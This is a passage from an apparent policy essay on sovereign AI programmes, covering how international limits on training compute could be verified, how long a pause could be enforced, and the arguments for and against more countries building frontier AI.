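The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when this maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. In further analysis, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had just done so. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was statistically significant in one version of the main analysis but not in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster would hurt everyone, so the experiment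 is a limited guide to what governments would do.

### Checking what a developer has done

Anyone with an antenna can check what a satellite is sending, but an AI developer can train a model for months without releasing anything for outsiders to check.

Hardware is the most visible part of training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes an agreement in which states would ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track newly made chips to ensure they went there too. Barnett argues that this is feasible for now because a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can then run on a single cluster of only a few chips. Governments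 would therefore find it much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control its use afterwards.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Any of the six could expose a violation that the others missed.

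Suppose power sensors show that a data centre ran 20,000 chips for 30 days, or 600,000 chip-days. The operator declares 450,000 chip-days of serving customers and 100,000 of permitted training, and inspectors could check this claim by rerunning a sample of the work on computers they trust. The other 50,000 chip-days are unexplained, enough to run 5,000 chips for ten days on something secret. But if the power readings are accurate only to within 10%, the total could be off by 60,000 chip-days, and inspectors can't tell whether any work went undeclared.

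Much of this technology doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in the checks, but say that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how often they would catch a government determined to cheat. Checking that a developer has followed a rule also doesn't show that the rule was a good one, since a model can stay under a computing limit and still be dangerous.

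The limit would also go out of date as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, in two years it would take about 11,000 at the slow rate and 28 at the fast one. Inspection would be difficult at the slow rate and practically impossible at the fast one. Governments could try to restrict the research that causes these improvements, but they would then have to track people and ideas as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that studies of how to verify such restrictions could also show people how to evade them.

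Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this could undermine any rule that exempts small clusters from inspection. Project Tapestry already trains shared models this way, and a government could use similar methods to hide a training run. Sovereign AI programmes also put more chips in more countries, any of which could refuse inspections or exclude its military data centres from them.

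### How long would there be to react?

Even good inspections help little if a cheater can win before anyone responds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a leading country and a follower six months behind it that agree to pause. At first, the follower would need 12 months to close that gap by cheating, because 81% of its initial progress had come from the leader's ideas and the leader has stopped producing new ones.

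But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project would go faster the later it started. After two years, catching up would take only 5.7 months. As that time shrank, inspections would have to become more thorough to deter cheating, until they cost more than the agreement was worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

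Better duplicates would let followers catch up sooner during a pause. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is convincing. A country that depends on a leader's ideas and chips slows down when the leader stops, while one with a complete AI industry of its own can carry on. The independence that sovereign AI is meant to provide would therefore make a pause harder to enforce.

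Gan's calculation is too optimistic in one way, since it includes only the money and staff that monitoring takes. Governments also worry that inspectors will learn military or commercial secrets, and for some of them that risk could matter more than the money and staff.

### The case for more developers

Duplication looks bad for safety so far, but there are also good arguments for it. The strongest is that a second developer limits the power of the first. If one country controlled the only frontier AI, it could set terms for everyone else, and others would find it hard to resist a mistake or abuse of power by its government. This argument is mostly missing from the racing models, in which an accident is the only disaster.

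Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, doubts that duplication would spread power very far. He argues that when governments treat AI as a national security issue, they concentrate power at home in large state-backed companies and people with security clearances, and that military projects then take money and staff from health and education. He also expects more countries to adopt a defensive attitude, making an arms race more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and would make it much harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. Several national AI programmes could therefore spread power among countries while concentrating it within each one.

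Concentrating the technology also has a drawback for safety agreements. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring can centralise information and power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That safeguard would be stronger if some of those parties had enough AI of their own to be able to refuse.

Duplication also gives more countries people who understand the technology. Singh and Sengupta, who both work for the consulting firm Accenture, observe that India has little influence over international technical standards, partly because it lacks the institutions to shape them. A government with its own engineers can more easily challenge another country's safety claims. Redundancy also helps safety testing, as it does satellite navigation. If each of two testing teams has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that both miss it is 4%, provided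 their errors are independent.

A country can have good testers without having a frontier developer, as Britain does. Bargaining power is harder to get without one, since Britain's testing didn't win it an exemption in June. Europe had more success over Galileo, partly because Washington knew that the satellites were coming even if it objected.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which a country that is behind gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both do better by keeping the deal than by breaking it, so it needs no outside enforcer. A country with a serious AI programme has something to offer in this bargain. But other countries might then start dangerous programmes to be rewarded for stopping them.

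An extra developer could even slow the race if it were unusually careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can improve outcomes in some conditions, and UChicago Harris reports that such a project could make private competitors more cautious. A national programme that a government starts for fear of falling behind seems less likely to put safety first.

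Many national programmes may be too far behind to affect the race. In the version of the *Racing to the Precipice* model where everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety depends only on how far ahead it is of the second-best team, so adding a much weaker third team changes nothing. This fits Späth's view that only the United States and China are racing for the lead. However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its model has just two equal players, while the real race may include companies and smaller states, so the effect of followers is still uncertain.

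A country too far behind to race for the lead in AI can still have an accident. If frontier models become dangerous at some level of ability, a follower will reach that level later, perhaps with fewer safety staff. Mozilla's estimate of a four-month gap between the best open and closed models suggests that the delay could be short. For a country that only wants a fallback, the risk depends on how dangerous models a few months behind the frontier turn out to be, and on whether it uses those months to learn from the leaders' mistakes.
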